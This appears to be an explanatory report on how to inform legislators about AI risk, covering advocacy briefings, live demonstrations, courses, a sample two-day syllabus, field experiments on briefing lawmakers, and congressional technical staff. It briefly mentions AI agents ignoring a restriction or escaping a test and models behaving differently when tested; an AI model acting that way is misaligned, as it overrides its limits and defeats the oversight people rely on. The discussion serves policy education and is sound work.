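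One reason to open this way is honesty. García Martínez thinks advocates who believe humanity is at risk don't help legislators by hiding it. A vaguer message could also backfire when an MP who signed up to "responsible AI" finds out what the campaign wants. And the request makes little sense without the reason, since a lesser harm such as phishing emails wouldn't justify banning a technology.

Many other advocates would start with harm that has already happened. Legislators can understand fraud or a hospital hack without any theory, and a committee can usually find a bill to deal with it. If the first claim sounds like science fiction, the listener may discount everything after it. A Social Change Lab trial offers some support for this, though it tested members of the British public rather than legislators. Of the several AI harms it compared, extinction did the least to make people willing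 to act.

Unlike members of the public reading a message, legislators in a private meeting have 45 minutes, can ask questions, and get a specific request at the end. The trial therefore doesn't refute ControlAI's approach. The 125 signatures don't show that the approach works better than a milder opening, because nobody tried one with a comparable group of parliamentarians. ControlAI could have tested this by choosing the opening at random for each of its 140 briefings. With 70 briefings in each group, it could have detected only a large difference, but that would still be useful to know.

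The best way to open a briefing probably depends on the listener's task. An MP deciding whether to back an international treaty needs to hear the worst case early. A committee staffer working on an incident-reporting clause would learn more from a recent incident. Both should hear the same facts by the end, if only because they may discuss the briefings with each other.

### Live demonstrations

CivAI, a Californian non-profit, shows legislators how people can use AI against them personally. Software engineers Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara founded it after ChatGPT came out. They take public information about a person, such as a LinkedIn profile, and use ordinary AI tools to produce a convincing phishing email, a compromising fake image or a scandalous news story.

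A demonstration for legislative staffers in Sacramento in May 2025 cloned the voice and face of Josh Lowenthal, a Democratic assemblymember who had agreed to take part. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* reports that Lowenthal found the clones "strikingly accurate". Another demonstration generated false reports of polling stations closing because of threats. Michael Moore, the information security chief at the Arizona secretary of state's office, showed CivAI's tool to election officials in all 15 counties and told Pluribus News that more people now say they really understand the danger.

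A demonstration has an advantage over a lecture because the audience can see that the tool works. Unlike ControlAI, CivAI makes no policy proposals, and Hiregowdara hopes only that legislators will act on the current state of the technology instead of an outdated impression. Yet a demonstration of danger still pushes people toward a particular view. Lowenthal said afterward that regulation was far behind and action was urgent. Someone who had spent an hour watching AI read medical scans might have reached a different conclusion.

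The bigger limitation is that demonstrations favor harms that are easy to show in a room, such as fraud and deepfakes, over loss of control, which is hard to show. Legislators may leave with a vivid picture of misuse and assume it is the whole subject. State committees already focus far more on fraud than on AI systems that pursue their own goals, so a popular demonstration could widen that imbalance. CivAI has since added a demonstration on biological attacks, in which the presenters have to show that a model can help with an attack without teaching the audience how to carry one out. To demonstrate loss of control, a presenter could replay the log of a test in which an agent ignored a restriction, stopping at each step to ask the audience what the agent will do next.

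### Courses

A course gives teachers time to find out what participants have misunderstood. Two days with six hours of teaching each provide as much teaching time as 16 of ControlAI's briefings, enough for participants to read a clause, get it wrong and try again.

Stanford HAI's boot camp for congressional staffers, which began in 2022, lasts about three days and takes place on the university's campus. Staffers from both parties attend, and the teachers are mainly academics. Staffers can leave Washington for that long during a recess, and they meet researchers they can call later about a bill. House ethics rules allow a university to pay for a staffer's trip of several days even if it employs lobbyists, while a company that employs lobbyists can normally pay only for a staffer to attend a one-day event.

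Courses are more valuable to state legislators because they have less help. Many work part-time and share a small pool of staff, so the member who attends may also be the person who reads the bill. The two-day workshop from CSG West, an association of legislators from the western states, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, is aimed at this group. The partnership is sensible because CSG West knows the legislators and AAAS knows the scientists. Members from several states can also compare bills before any of them has passed one. However, Montana and Nevada hold regular sessions only every second year, so what a member learns may be out of date by the next session.

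A more local organization, the California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), runs California's Legislative Academy on AI. CCST is a non-profit that the legislature helped to create in 1988. It draws on the state's universities and research laboratories, and it places scientists in legislative offices as fellows. A legislator who takes a class from CCST can therefore go back to the same organization when a bill comes up, which is much harder after a one-off event with visiting speakers.

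The Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where Samuel Hammond works, runs programmes for people in Washington from a centre-right position. A Republican staffer who suspects a university of wanting more regulation may accept the same facts about model testing from people who generally want less. But a staffer who learns from only one political side will miss some of the objections, so these programmes work best alongside a course from an organisation with different politics.

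The OpenAI Academy, OpenAI's free training programme, has brought a session to Mississippi. OpenAI, which AI laws would regulate, both funds and teaches the programme. Its staff know its products better than any outsider, and a state with a small budget may have no other offer, but they are a poor choice to explain how strict the law should be.

Who teaches a course and what it covers probably matter more than an extra day. People can sit through three days of lectures and still be unable to read a definition in a bill, while half a day spent on a real bill could teach them how. Attendance figures and satisfaction forms won't show whether participants learned this, because people tend to rate an enjoyable speaker highly. To find out, organisers would need to give participants the same bill-reading task before and after the course.

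### Learning to use AI and learning to govern it

Courses on "AI for legislators" teach two different skills, using AI at work and making law about it. Training in using AI covers how to write a good request, check the answer and keep constituents' data private.

Most of what the OpenAI Academy offers the public is about using AI. The Inter-Parliamentary Union also concentrates on parliaments' own use of AI, though it tracks AI policy as well. Its *Guidelines for AI in parliaments* (2024) cover how parliaments can safely adopt AI for tasks such as transcribing debates or sorting amendments.

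Training people to use AI tools is worthwhile. Offices have already pasted chatbot answers into official documents, and an afternoon of instruction might prevent that from happening again. It also gives people who have never tried a current model some idea of what it can do. But even an excellent course of this kind may not cover who audits developers or why a model might behave differently in a test, so a legislature that reports having trained 80% of its members in AI may have taught almost none of them anything about AI safety.

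Training in how to use AI tools and training in AI governance also suit different teachers. A company is well placed to explain how its product works, and its interest in selling licences does limited harm if the chamber's technology staff attend. But the same company has a stake in how AI is governed. Separate sessions, with different names and sponsors, would make clear to legislators which kind of training they are getting.

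### Members who studied AI formally

A few members of Congress have studied AI in much more depth than a boot camp allows. Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the Great American AI Act, earned an engineering degree at Caltech and a master's in artificial intelligence at the University of California, Los Angeles, then ran a video game company. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, enrolled at George Mason University in his seventies to study machine learning. He had to begin with undergraduate courses, which he fitted around his job in Congress.

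Obernolte and Beyer have both become central to AI policy in the House. Obernolte chaired its AI task force, which published a long bipartisan report in December 2024, and Beyer helped lead the September 2026 letter asking for floor votes on AI bills. How much their studies contributed is unclear, since people who care enough to take a degree in the subject would probably have worked on it anyway.

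Obernolte earned his master's in the 1990s, long before large language models, so few of the technical details can still apply. But he presumably kept the ability to follow a technical argument and to notice when a witness avoids one, which lasts longer than knowledge of any particular system.

Formal study doesn't make members agree about the danger, either. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree who co-chaired the task force with Obernolte, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. lgonza found no other sitting legislator anywhere who had done so before ControlAI's campaign. Obernolte has played down fears of robots taking over and emphasized nearer problems, such as privacy and misinformation, but the FRONTIER Act, which he sponsors, does cover loss of control. A better understanding of AI seems to have given the two enough common ground to write a report together,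 without making them agree about the largest risks.

Few legislators will take a degree, and a legislature doesn't need many who do. One or two in each party can be enough if their colleagues trust them and they sit on the relevant committees. The rest need shorter training that still makes them practise.

### An illustrative two-day syllabus

The illustrative programme below combines parts of the designs above, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It is designed for 12 legislators, each bringing one staffer, and would run during a recess with a university or scientific society in charge of the teaching.

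| Time | Session | What participants do |
|---|---|---|
| **Day 1** | | |
| 9:00–9:30 | Starting point | Answer ten factual questions anonymously and rate their confidence in each answer |
| 9:30–11:00 | How developers make a model | Watch an instructor train a very small model, then try to remove one bad habit from it |
| 11:15–12:30 | Demonstrations | See a fake email about a volunteer, then predict each step of an agent that ignored a restriction |
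| 13:30–15:00 | Testing | Design a safety test in small groups, then look for ways a dangerous model could pass another group's test |
| 15:15–16:45 | Expert disagreement | Question two researchers, one worried about loss of control and one sceptical, after each has stated the other's best argument |
| **Day 2** | | |
| 9:00–10:30 | Definitions | Decide which of five real incidents a reporting clause covers, then rewrite the clause |
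| 10:45–12:15 | Mock hearing | Question a "company witness" about a safety claim, with staffers passing notes |
| 13:15–14:45 | Emergency | Respond to news on a Friday evening that an AI agent has escaped a test, using only powers that exist in current law |
| 15:00–16:00 | Interests | Hear a large developer, a startup, a campaigner and a regulator argue about the same clause |
| 16:00–16:45 | Next steps | Answer the ten questions again and choose one task to finish within a month |

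Members and staffers attend in pairs so that both learn the material. Stanford's boot camp teaches staffers, who may then have to persuade a member who wasn't there, while a course for members alone may leave them having to persuade their staffers. In the mock hearing, each pair can practise turning a technical doubt into a question that a witness can't easily dodge, as they will have to do in public.

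The course doesn't cover how to write chatbot prompts, and anyone who needs that training can take it on another day. Company representatives speak on the second afternoon, as one side of an argument, when participants know enough to challenge them. Companies neither pay for the course nor choose its content.

The session on expert disagreement is the easiest to get wrong. Participants may side with the better speaker and think they have learned something about AI. Having each speaker begin with the other's best argument reduces this risk a little. The chair should then ask both speakers what evidence would change their minds and let the staffers write down the answers, since the staffers will be in the office when such evidence appears.

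A legislature that can spare only one day should keep the sessions on testing, expert disagreement and definitions, with half an hour on how developers make a model. The mock hearing and the emergency exercise take the most preparation and could be held later, perhaps when a real bill is expected. Members will leave for calls and urgent business even during a recess, so each exercise has to make sense to someone who missed the previous one. The organisers should send out the ten questions a third time after three months, because a high score on the second afternoon may only mean that members remember what they heard that morning.

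## What experiments show about informing legislators

A legislator who signs a statement, asks a good question or votes for a bill after a briefing might have done the same without it. Researchers usually estimate the briefing's effect with a field experiment, in which they randomly assign people in their normal setting to different treatments and compare the results. With enough people in each group, a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

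Researchers have run such experiments on congressional offices, state legislators, mayors and civil servants. Between them, they measured four kinds of outcome:

- **attention**: whether someone opens an email, clicks a link or comes to a meeting
- **knowledge**: whether they can answer questions about the subject or judge evidence correctly
- **stated position**: whether they publicly back something, for example by co-sponsoring a bill
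- **votes and bill text**: how they vote and what they write into law

Informing legislators can affect their engagement, knowledge and votes, but a change in one may not lead to a change in another. Staff can click on a fact sheet without learning anything from it, and a member who fully understands a bill may still vote with their party.

### Emails about AI and other subjects

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested outreach about AI itself. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, inviting legislators to a webinar that December. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the US and China. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. The control group got only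 background on the think tank and a link to its website. An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked a link to the material, registered for the webinar, or attended it.

Emails with expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28% over the control, and emails with stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. It made no difference whether the emails presented AI as an economic or an ethical issue.

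Both figures are relative to the control group, so the number of extra offices that respond depends on how many respond to a plain email. If 5% do, a 28% increase raises the share to 6.4%, or 14 more offices per thousand. If 20% do, the same increase adds 56 per thousand. Mass emails usually get few responses, so the gain is probably closer to 14.

A click shows that someone in the office, perhaps an intern, was briefly curious, but not that anyone read the fact sheet, understood it or told the member about it. Part of the increase may have occurred only because a link to a fact sheet is more inviting than one to an organization's home page. Registering for a webinar takes more effort, but it is still a measure of interest.

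Schiff and Schiff report that in their study, legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more, although the others presumably needed the information more. But legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI law were also more likely to engage. The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT came out, when an email about AI was still a novelty in most state capitols. Such an email would have far more competition now.

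Other email experiments suggest that getting legislators to open an email doesn't ensure that they engage further. For *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (2022), Purtle, Nelson and colleagues emailed state legislators material on childhood adversity, such as abuse and neglect. According to *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* (2022), a summary of the trial, legislators opened the first email 42.6% more often when it combined data from their own state with economic evidence than when it had the state data alone. The increase came from Democrats. But legislators who got this version were no more likely to click on the policy brief or ask to consult the researchers.

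Stories can also backfire. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes a series of trials with fact sheets on substance use. Legislators clicked more often when senders told a story about their own experience or why they studied the subject. When the story was about someone else, legislators opened the email, replied to it and clicked on the fact sheet less often. Yet the AI emails did well with the story of Robert Williams's arrest, which was also about someone else, so this pattern may not hold for every subject. A story that gets attention may still reduce support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories can make state legislators less supportive of childcare policies.

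Campaigners often bring opinion polls to legislators, as ControlAI does in its briefings. In a field experiment reported in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, Kalla (2018) found that most state legislators weren't interested in learning what the public thought. A poll may still help a member who has already decided to act and needs to justify that decision.

### Matching researchers with congressional offices

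The most ambitious trial in Congress went well beyond email. Crowley, Scott and colleagues, in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, tested the Research-to-Policy Collaboration (RPC), a programme that puts offices in touch with researchers who study what the office is already working on. It has four steps:

1. A trained policy associate meets the office's staff and asks about their goals and what evidence they need.
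2. The RPC gathers researchers with the right expertise into a "rapid response network" and teaches them how Congress works, how to present research to its staff, and what the lobbying rules allow.
3. It matches a small team of these researchers with the office.
4. The researchers and staff meet, with the RPC's help. The office can then ask for a fact sheet, a briefing, a witness for a hearing, or help with the wording of a bill.

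The hope is that staff will later call the researchers without the RPC's help. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that an earlier pilot with ten offices produced 79 requests for evidence. Those requests showed demand, but the pilot had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether the programme changed what offices did.

The trial ran in 2019 and dealt with child and family policy. Crowley and colleagues randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to the RPC or to a control group that got publicly available research materials. They also randomly assigned 226 researchers to the RPC or to a standard course on working with policymakers. Contact with policymakers fell significantly over the trial among researchers assigned to the standard course, but not among those assigned to the RPC.

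Staffers answered a survey before the trial and again about six months later. Those in the RPC group rated research 7% more valuable for understanding issues (p = 0.04), but not detectably more valuable for shaping policy directly (p = 0.77) or for defending and attacking existing proposals (p = 0.36). If the programme had no effect, one test would have about a 4% chance of producing a result at least as strong as the first, and three independent tests would have about an 11.5% chance of producing at least one. The survey is therefore weak evidence that the RPC changed staffers' views of research.

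In the six months after the programme began, the offices introduced 2,029 pieces of legislation. Of these, 405 were about children and families, and 108 of those 405 contained research language. The paper reports that "23.30% more" RPC offices than control offices introduced a bill with such language. The two groups had not differed in the six months before the trial. The RPC did not increase the number of offices introducing child and family bills.

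The main text gives no p-value for this result, and the strength of the evidence depends on whether "23.30% more" means percentage points or a relative increase. Overall, 65.22% of offices introduced at least one such bill, and the published percentages fit a total of 92 offices. The estimates here assume that the two groups were equal in size. If the figure means percentage points, about 77% of RPC offices and 54% of control offices introduced such a bill. A gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, which would make the result fairly good evidence. If it means a relative increase, the shares are about 72% and 58%, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 17% of the time, which is too often for the result to be good evidence.

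It is also unclear whether the research language reflects what staffers learned. The coders counted calls for new studies as well as references to scientific findings, and a bill can cite research that doesn't support it. Offices could ask researchers to supply wording, so researchers may have written some of the language. That could improve a bill, but it wouldn't show that anyone in the office had learned the subject. The RPC also recruited offices by asking for a meeting, so those least interested in research probably stayed out.

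The people who developed the programme also evaluated it, so an independent team should run the next trial.

### Seventy-five emails during the pandemic

Meetings take a lot of staff time, so the same group tried a less time-consuming method during the Covid-19 pandemic. In the SCOPE trial (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023, *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*), researchers emailed short fact sheets to 3,034 state legislators on health committees and to their staff. Each legislator got up to 75 emails over about a year, on subjects such as masks, violence and drug use. Another 1,016 legislators got none. Legislators could reply directly to the researcher, and each mailing led on average to two meaningful exchanges, such as a request to meet.

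Scott and colleagues then counted the legislators' social media posts about Covid-19 that contained any of roughly 200 research phrases. They estimated with a statistical model that the emails raised the number of these posts by 24% (p = 0.02). Over 16 months, legislators in the email group averaged 1.59 such posts and those in the control group averaged 1.36. About 70% of the legislators published none.

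Up to 75 emails produced roughly one extra post for every four legislators. Nobody checked whether the posts were accurate, and a post can say "studies show" and still make a false claim. The emails also made legislators less likely to post about producing new research. The paper's abstract gives the drop as 31%, but the rate ratio of 0.31 in its results means a drop of 69%. The exchanges with offices may have been more valuable than the posts. Each mailing to 3,000 offices led to only two exchanges, but one of them could have led to testimony at a hearing.

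### The same facts from a staffer and a lobbyist

Face-to-face briefings have the clearest effect on what legislators publicly support. In an experiment reported in *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018), a staffer from a state legislature's bipartisan Veterans Caucus briefed 76 legislators, each on four bills chosen at random from a set of 16 on veterans' affairs. The staffer used one-page reports on the problem, the current law and the cost. All 76 agreed to a meeting.

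This design compares each legislator's decisions on briefed bills with their decisions on other bills. Legislators co-sponsored 8.1% of the bills they were not briefed on and 13.5% of those they were, an increase of more than 60%. The effect was about the same for bills that reached the floor, which every legislator would have heard of by then, so the briefings probably did more than make legislators aware that a bill existed.

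One bill had a serious drafting error, which the staffer's briefing covered. The published percentages fit 16 of 21 briefed legislators voting for the bill, compared with 51 of 55 others. Zelizer calls this reassuring because it suggests that members care whether a bill is well made. But this is a single bill, picked out after the fact, and the result is only just significant on a one-sided test. It is also less reassuring that the sponsor had corrected the error before the vote, so some briefed members may have been acting on outdated information. AI bills also change quickly, and a member who had learned the June draft of the Great American AI Act thoroughly would have been wrong about several parts of the July bill.

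In a follow-up the next year, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer tested whether it mattered who gave the briefing (*The Limits of Lobbying*, 2023). The same staffer briefed some legislators, while a citizen advocate gave others the same information. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had interned in the legislature, attended Veterans Caucus meetings and knew many members. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him.

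The staffer's briefings raised support for the bills by about four percentage points, close to the first year's result. The advocate's briefings had no detectable effect. Legislators may have trusted the staffer more because he worked for them and had no cause to promote. But with only one staffer and one advocate, we can't tell whether the difference came from their jobs or their personalities. The staffer had also spent a year building a reputation for reliable briefings.

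Three more experiments each covered around 200 legislators in a northern state with a full-time legislature. Lobbyists for colleges and universities emailed some of the legislators a research sheet or economic forecasts, and asked them to tweet their support for education funding. None of the three had a significant effect. Of the legislators who got the sheet in two successive years, 1.2% tweeted support, compared with 2.4% of those who never got it. In the last experiment, nobody in either group tweeted, so that experiment could hardly have detected a small benefit.

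These null results don't show that lobbying fails in general. Camp and colleagues point out that the bills and budget items were already largely settled, and that lobbyists may have more influence when someone is still drafting the text. That would fit the RPC trial, where researchers met staff who were still deciding what to write. Camp and colleagues also cite an experiment in which lobbyists changed legislators' positions by taking staffers to dinner, but not by meeting the staffers in the capitol, so the setting and the relationship may matter as much as the facts.

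Advocates for AI safety should take the finding seriously all the same. ControlAI's signatures don't contradict it, since that campaign had no comparison group.

### Mayors in Brazil and civil servants in Pakistan

The best evidence that information can change policy itself comes from local government in Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with a national association of municipalities that expected 1,818 mayors at its convention. They invited 881 of these mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter explained what the letters say and described several randomised trials in which the letters had increased payment. Mayors who attended received a short printed summary.

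Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended. The researchers surveyed municipal officials 15 to 24 months later and found that about 32% of the control municipalities were sending such letters. Attending the session raised this share by ten percentage points. Since most invited mayors didn't attend, an invitation raised it by roughly four points (0.379 × 10). That is still a large effect for one 45-minute meeting, especially so long afterwards.

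Tax reminder letters are close to an ideal case because they are cheap, they have solid evidence behind them, and a mayor can adopt them without winning a vote. The session also came from an organization the mayors already trusted. Some mayors may have adopted the letters just because they heard of them, and Hjort and colleagues accept that a recommendation without any research might have worked as well.

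Brazilian mayors can act largely on their own on what they learn, and so can some senior civil servants. In Pakistan, Sultan Mehmood, Shaheen Naseer and Daniel Chen studied officials at an academy that trains deputy ministers, who are civil servants there, not elected politicians. According to the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*, the researchers randomly gave them either *Mastering 'Metrics*, an accessible book on how to tell cause from correlation, or a self-help book. The officials then summarized their book and explained how they would use it.

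Unusually, this trial measured knowledge with real examinations. Mehmood (2022), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, reports that the training raised scores in national exams on research methods and public policy by 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations, enough to move an official from the middle of the class to between the 69th and 79th percentile. The officials' stated regard for quantitative evidence rose by 1.32 standard deviations, and they commissioned four times as many randomised trials.

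These are very large effects for a book and some homework. People who have just written about the value of econometrics know what answer a researcher hopes for, so their exam scores are more convincing than their stated regard for the subject. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2022), which registers the project's two experiments, dates from December 2022, about six months after the conference for which Mehmood summarised these results. It therefore can't show that the researchers chose these outcomes in advance.

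The Pakistani design may be more useful in Britain than in the United States, because British civil servants work out most of a bill before Parliament sees it. The design also required participants to use what they had read, which ordinary briefings rarely do.

### Reading evidence to fit a view

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether it supports what you already want to believe. For example, a legislator who opposes regulation might look hard for flaws in a study that finds dangerous AI behaviour, but accept an equally weak study that finds no danger. If most politicians do this, giving them more evidence could make them more confident in their views without making them any less divided.

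A 2019 study by Martin Baekgaard and colleagues found that politicians tend to interpret evidence in line with their existing attitudes. *Training Policy Makers in Econometrics*, the full paper on the Pakistani trial, cites this study and several others as a reason to teach officials how to weigh evidence before giving them more.

Hjort and colleagues found little sign of the problem in Brazil. In a separate experiment, they asked 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, to predict how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores. The officials could then give up tickets in a prize draw to see the result of a real study, and on average they gave up about $36 worth. Those who saw a result moved their estimates towards it, and moved further if the study was large. They responded about equally to good and bad news. But about a quarter didn't change their estimates,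 and the tests for bias were not very precise.

The two findings may both be right. Being wrong about the exact effect of a preschool programme seldom threatens a mayor's political identity, but a politician who has campaigned for or against something has much more to lose by being wrong about it. AI safety may be becoming an issue of the second kind as parties and donors take sides, which would make teaching legislators early more effective than teaching them late.

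Zelizer's briefings mostly persuaded legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's bills, which widened another kind of division among those briefed. This can happen without any bias. A little more certainty is enough to persuade a member who was almost ready to co-sponsor, while a member who dislikes the bill can learn just as much and still say no. A trial that counts only co-sponsors would not measure what the opponent learned.

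Discussion among members of both parties may help. In another of Zelizer's experiments, members of a caucus discussed randomly chosen bills together. This increased support most among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. They had been less willing to back the other party's bills than their general views would predict, and the discussion removed most of that reluctance. A bipartisan AI caucus could try this with a real clause with very little effort.

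### Which study measured what

| Study | Attention | Knowledge | Stated position or attitude | Votes, bill text or policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff, state legislative offices | Engagement up 28% (expert information) and 34% (stories) | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Purtle and colleagues, state legislators | More emails opened, no more clicks | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
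| Crowley and colleagues, congressional offices | Not an outcome | Not measured for offices | Research rated 7% more valuable for understanding issues | More offices with research language in bills |
| Scott and colleagues, state legislators | About two exchanges per mailing | Not measured | 24% more posts with research language | Not measured |
| Zelizer, briefings in one state | All 76 accepted a meeting | Not measured | Co-sponsorship up from 8.1% to 13.5% | Fewer votes for one flawed bill |
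| Camp and colleagues, two state legislatures | Most assigned meetings took place | Not measured | No effect from lobbyists, up four points from a staffer | Not measured |
| Hjort and colleagues, Brazilian mayors and officials | 37.9% of invited mayors came | Estimates moved towards the research | Not measured | Use of reminder letters up ten points among attenders |
| Mehmood, Pakistani civil servants | Not measured | Exam scores up 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations | Higher regard for quantitative evidence | More randomised trials commissioned |

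The knowledge column has only two results, from Brazilian municipal officials and Pakistani civil servants. None of these experiments tested whether teaching members of a legislature about a subject improved their understanding of it. The trials with the clearest effects on bills and positions could have worked through trust or convenience, or because somebody else did the drafting.

### From child policy to AI

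Some of these results probably apply to AI, because they depend more on how legislatures work than on the subject. Legislators are short of time whatever the bill is about. They also have to decide whom to trust, and a staffer with no stake in the outcome is easier to trust than an advocate. Help with a draft is likely to be more useful than a fact sheet about a finished text.

Others depend on the state of the research. A child policy expert can often point to trials showing that a programme works, but nobody can run a trial on whether audits prevent an AI catastrophe, and experts disagree about how likely one is. The RPC's measure of success could therefore be misleading for AI, because a bill that requires "evidence-based" safety tests would score well even though no test can yet establish that a frontier model is safe.

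Opposition matters too. No veterans' groups had registered lobbyists in Zelizer's state, and only one of the 16 bills drew any votes against it. Well-funded companies, and sometimes the White House, oppose frontier AI bills. A trusted briefing might still persuade a few legislators to co-sponsor despite that opposition, but four or five percentage points is a reasonable upper guess for the increase in co-sponsorship until someone tests it.

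The Brazilian result is the easiest to overgeneralize. A mayor can adopt a reminder letter alone, but passing an incident-reporting law takes agreement among hundreds of people, most of whom won't have attended the teaching session. The closest equivalents in AI are small acts that one member of Congress controls, such as asking a company witness who ran a safety test or requesting an audit from the GAO. An hour's teaching could plausibly increase those.

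### A trial of AI safety education

The two-day workshop from CSG West and the AAAS would suit a randomized trial. *Shaping the Future of AI* (Patel, 2025) reports that nearly 30 state legislators attended the one in Sacramento. If a workshop had more applicants than places, organizers could draw lots to teach half of them now and the other half six months later. Everyone would still get the course, and those waiting would form the control group.

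A single workshop of 30 legislators is too small for a reliable trial. With 15 in each group, the effect would have to be about one standard deviation, larger than the exam gains in Pakistan, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation would take about 63 in each group. Allowing for dropouts, that is about 150 legislators, or five workshops. Several states or organizations could use the same test and pool their results.

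The main outcome should be how well participants can judge whether a bill's clauses work. Each participant would get several short clauses, some sound and some with a planted fault, such as a reporting duty that doesn't cover the incident it was written for. They would say which clauses work and why, and markers who don't know who has taken the course would score the answers. The score should reward accepting sound clauses as well as rejecting faulty ones, because someone who has become suspicious of everything would reject both. This test also avoids treating support for regulation as a sign of knowledge.

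The same test could detect motivated reasoning. Half the participants would see a fault that lets companies escape a duty, and the other half would see a similar fault that gives a regulator unlimited power. If participants find only the faults that their own side would object to, the course has made them better at arguing but not at judging.

Zelizer's method is better suited to measuring effects on votes, because a workshop for 75 people is unlikely to change enough votes to measure. If a chamber's nonpartisan staff briefed 80 members on a random quarter of 20 AI bills, the trial would have 1,600 pairs of members and bills to compare. Twenty bills is realistic, since the 48 states that considered AI bills in 2026 averaged about 28 each. The trial would probably understate the effect, because members talk to each other and follow colleagues' cues, so some of it would spread to members who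 hadn't had the briefing.

Researchers should test the participants again three months later, while the legislature is in session if possible. By then at least one fact from the course will probably be out of date. The researchers could include in the test a clause that depends on that fact and a short news item reporting the change, then see whether people who took the course notice that their old answer is now wrong.

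## Technical experts on staff and in advisory offices

Few legislators will be able to judge a definition of catastrophic risk on their own, but they can rely on someone who works for them to do it. This expert might be on a member's personal staff, on a committee's staff, in an agency that serves the whole legislature, or on loan from a university for a year. An adviser in a member's office can speak up minutes before a vote, but usually covers many other subjects and may lose the job when the member loses an election. An expert in a central agency can study one subject for years, but may hear about an important amendment only after the committee has voted.

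New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Role of State Legislators with STEM Backgrounds in Advancing Evidence-Informed AI Legislation* (2024) cites research showing that state legislators with a scientific education often act as trusted sources for their colleagues. It suggests that insiders may be better than think tanks or journalists at getting research into policy because they already have relationships and regular access. The experiment by Camp and colleagues supports this a little, since briefings won support for bills only when they came from the legislature's own staffer. A legislature can decide how many scientists it hires, though not how many the voters elect.

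### Committee and personal staff

Congress employs fewer specialists than it used to. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, reported in November 2023 that congressional committees had lost more than 1,000 positions over three decades. The House science committee, one of the two committees that received the FRONTIER Act, lost nearly 45% of its staff between 1994 and 2016. In a 2016 survey of senior congressional staffers, 81% said access to good nonpartisan expertise was very important, but 24% were very satisfied with the access they had.

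Only 2% of congressional staff have PhDs, which suggests that few offices have anyone trained to find the weak point in a technical paper. The figure doesn't measure competence, since a good lawyer without a PhD may read an AI bill better than a physicist would.

Keeping technical experts is as hard as finding them. The Brennan Center attributes high turnover partly to inadequate pay, and AI companies can offer salaries and shares that Congress cannot match. By the time of the Brennan Center's report, the House had separated staff pay from members' pay. That removed a cap on pay for a few senior staff, but didn't by itself increase any office's budget.

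Between 2005 and 2011, Congress spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" of sensors, radar and cameras along the border. Boeing built the fence, and it didn't work properly. There were signs of trouble by 2007, but they apparently never came up in congressional oversight. Boeing testified that year that the fence would use proven technology, and Congress seems to have accepted this. A committee staffer with an engineering background might have asked for the test results. The Brennan Center uses the case to argue for more staff, but the case doesn't quite prove the point, because the department that bought the fence had technical staff of its own.

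One good reason to put some experts in a central support agency instead of in members' offices is that these agencies must be nonpartisan, while personal and committee staff work for one side. Research cited by the Brennan Center found that even the most ideological staffers trusted the support agencies twice as much as outside sources that shared their politics.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

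Technology assessment is the impartial study, for a legislature, of a technology's likely effects and the policy options. From the 1970s to the 1990s, Congress had an agency for this, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

The idea for the Office of Technology Assessment came from members of Congress who felt outmatched by the executive branch. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that when committees wanted expert advice on a scientific programme, they often relied on the scientists who had thought it up and would spend the money. Congress had no independent advisers, as the president did. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 was meant to fix this. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes how the Act's drafters tried to keep the new office both useful and neutral.

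A board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, set the office's policies. The chair alternated between the two chambers. The board appointed a director, who served for up to six years and sat on the board without a vote. A separate council advised the board. It included ten outside members, mostly eminent scientists and engineers, along with the heads of the GAO (then called the General Accounting Office) and the Congressional Research Service (CRS).

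A typical study went like this:

1. A committee chair asked for it, sometimes on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The board could also start a study, and so could the director after consulting the board.
2. The board approved the request.
3. OTA staff formed a project team, hired contractors with specialist knowledge, and convened a panel of experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another.
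4. The team drafted the report, and outside experts reviewed it.
5. The report went to the committee that had asked for it, and normally to the public. It set out the options and their likely consequences, but didn't recommend one.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) deliberately gave Congress options without recommending one. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University, a former House committee staffer, contrasted this with the National Academies, which usually bring experts together to agree on what Congress should do. Peha thought many members would rather have a trustworthy list of options, with the pros and cons of each, and make up their own minds. An OTA-style report on the computing threshold in the Great American AI Act would have explained which companies each possible number covered, what compliance would cost them, and which dangerous models each number missed, then left the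 choice to the sponsors.

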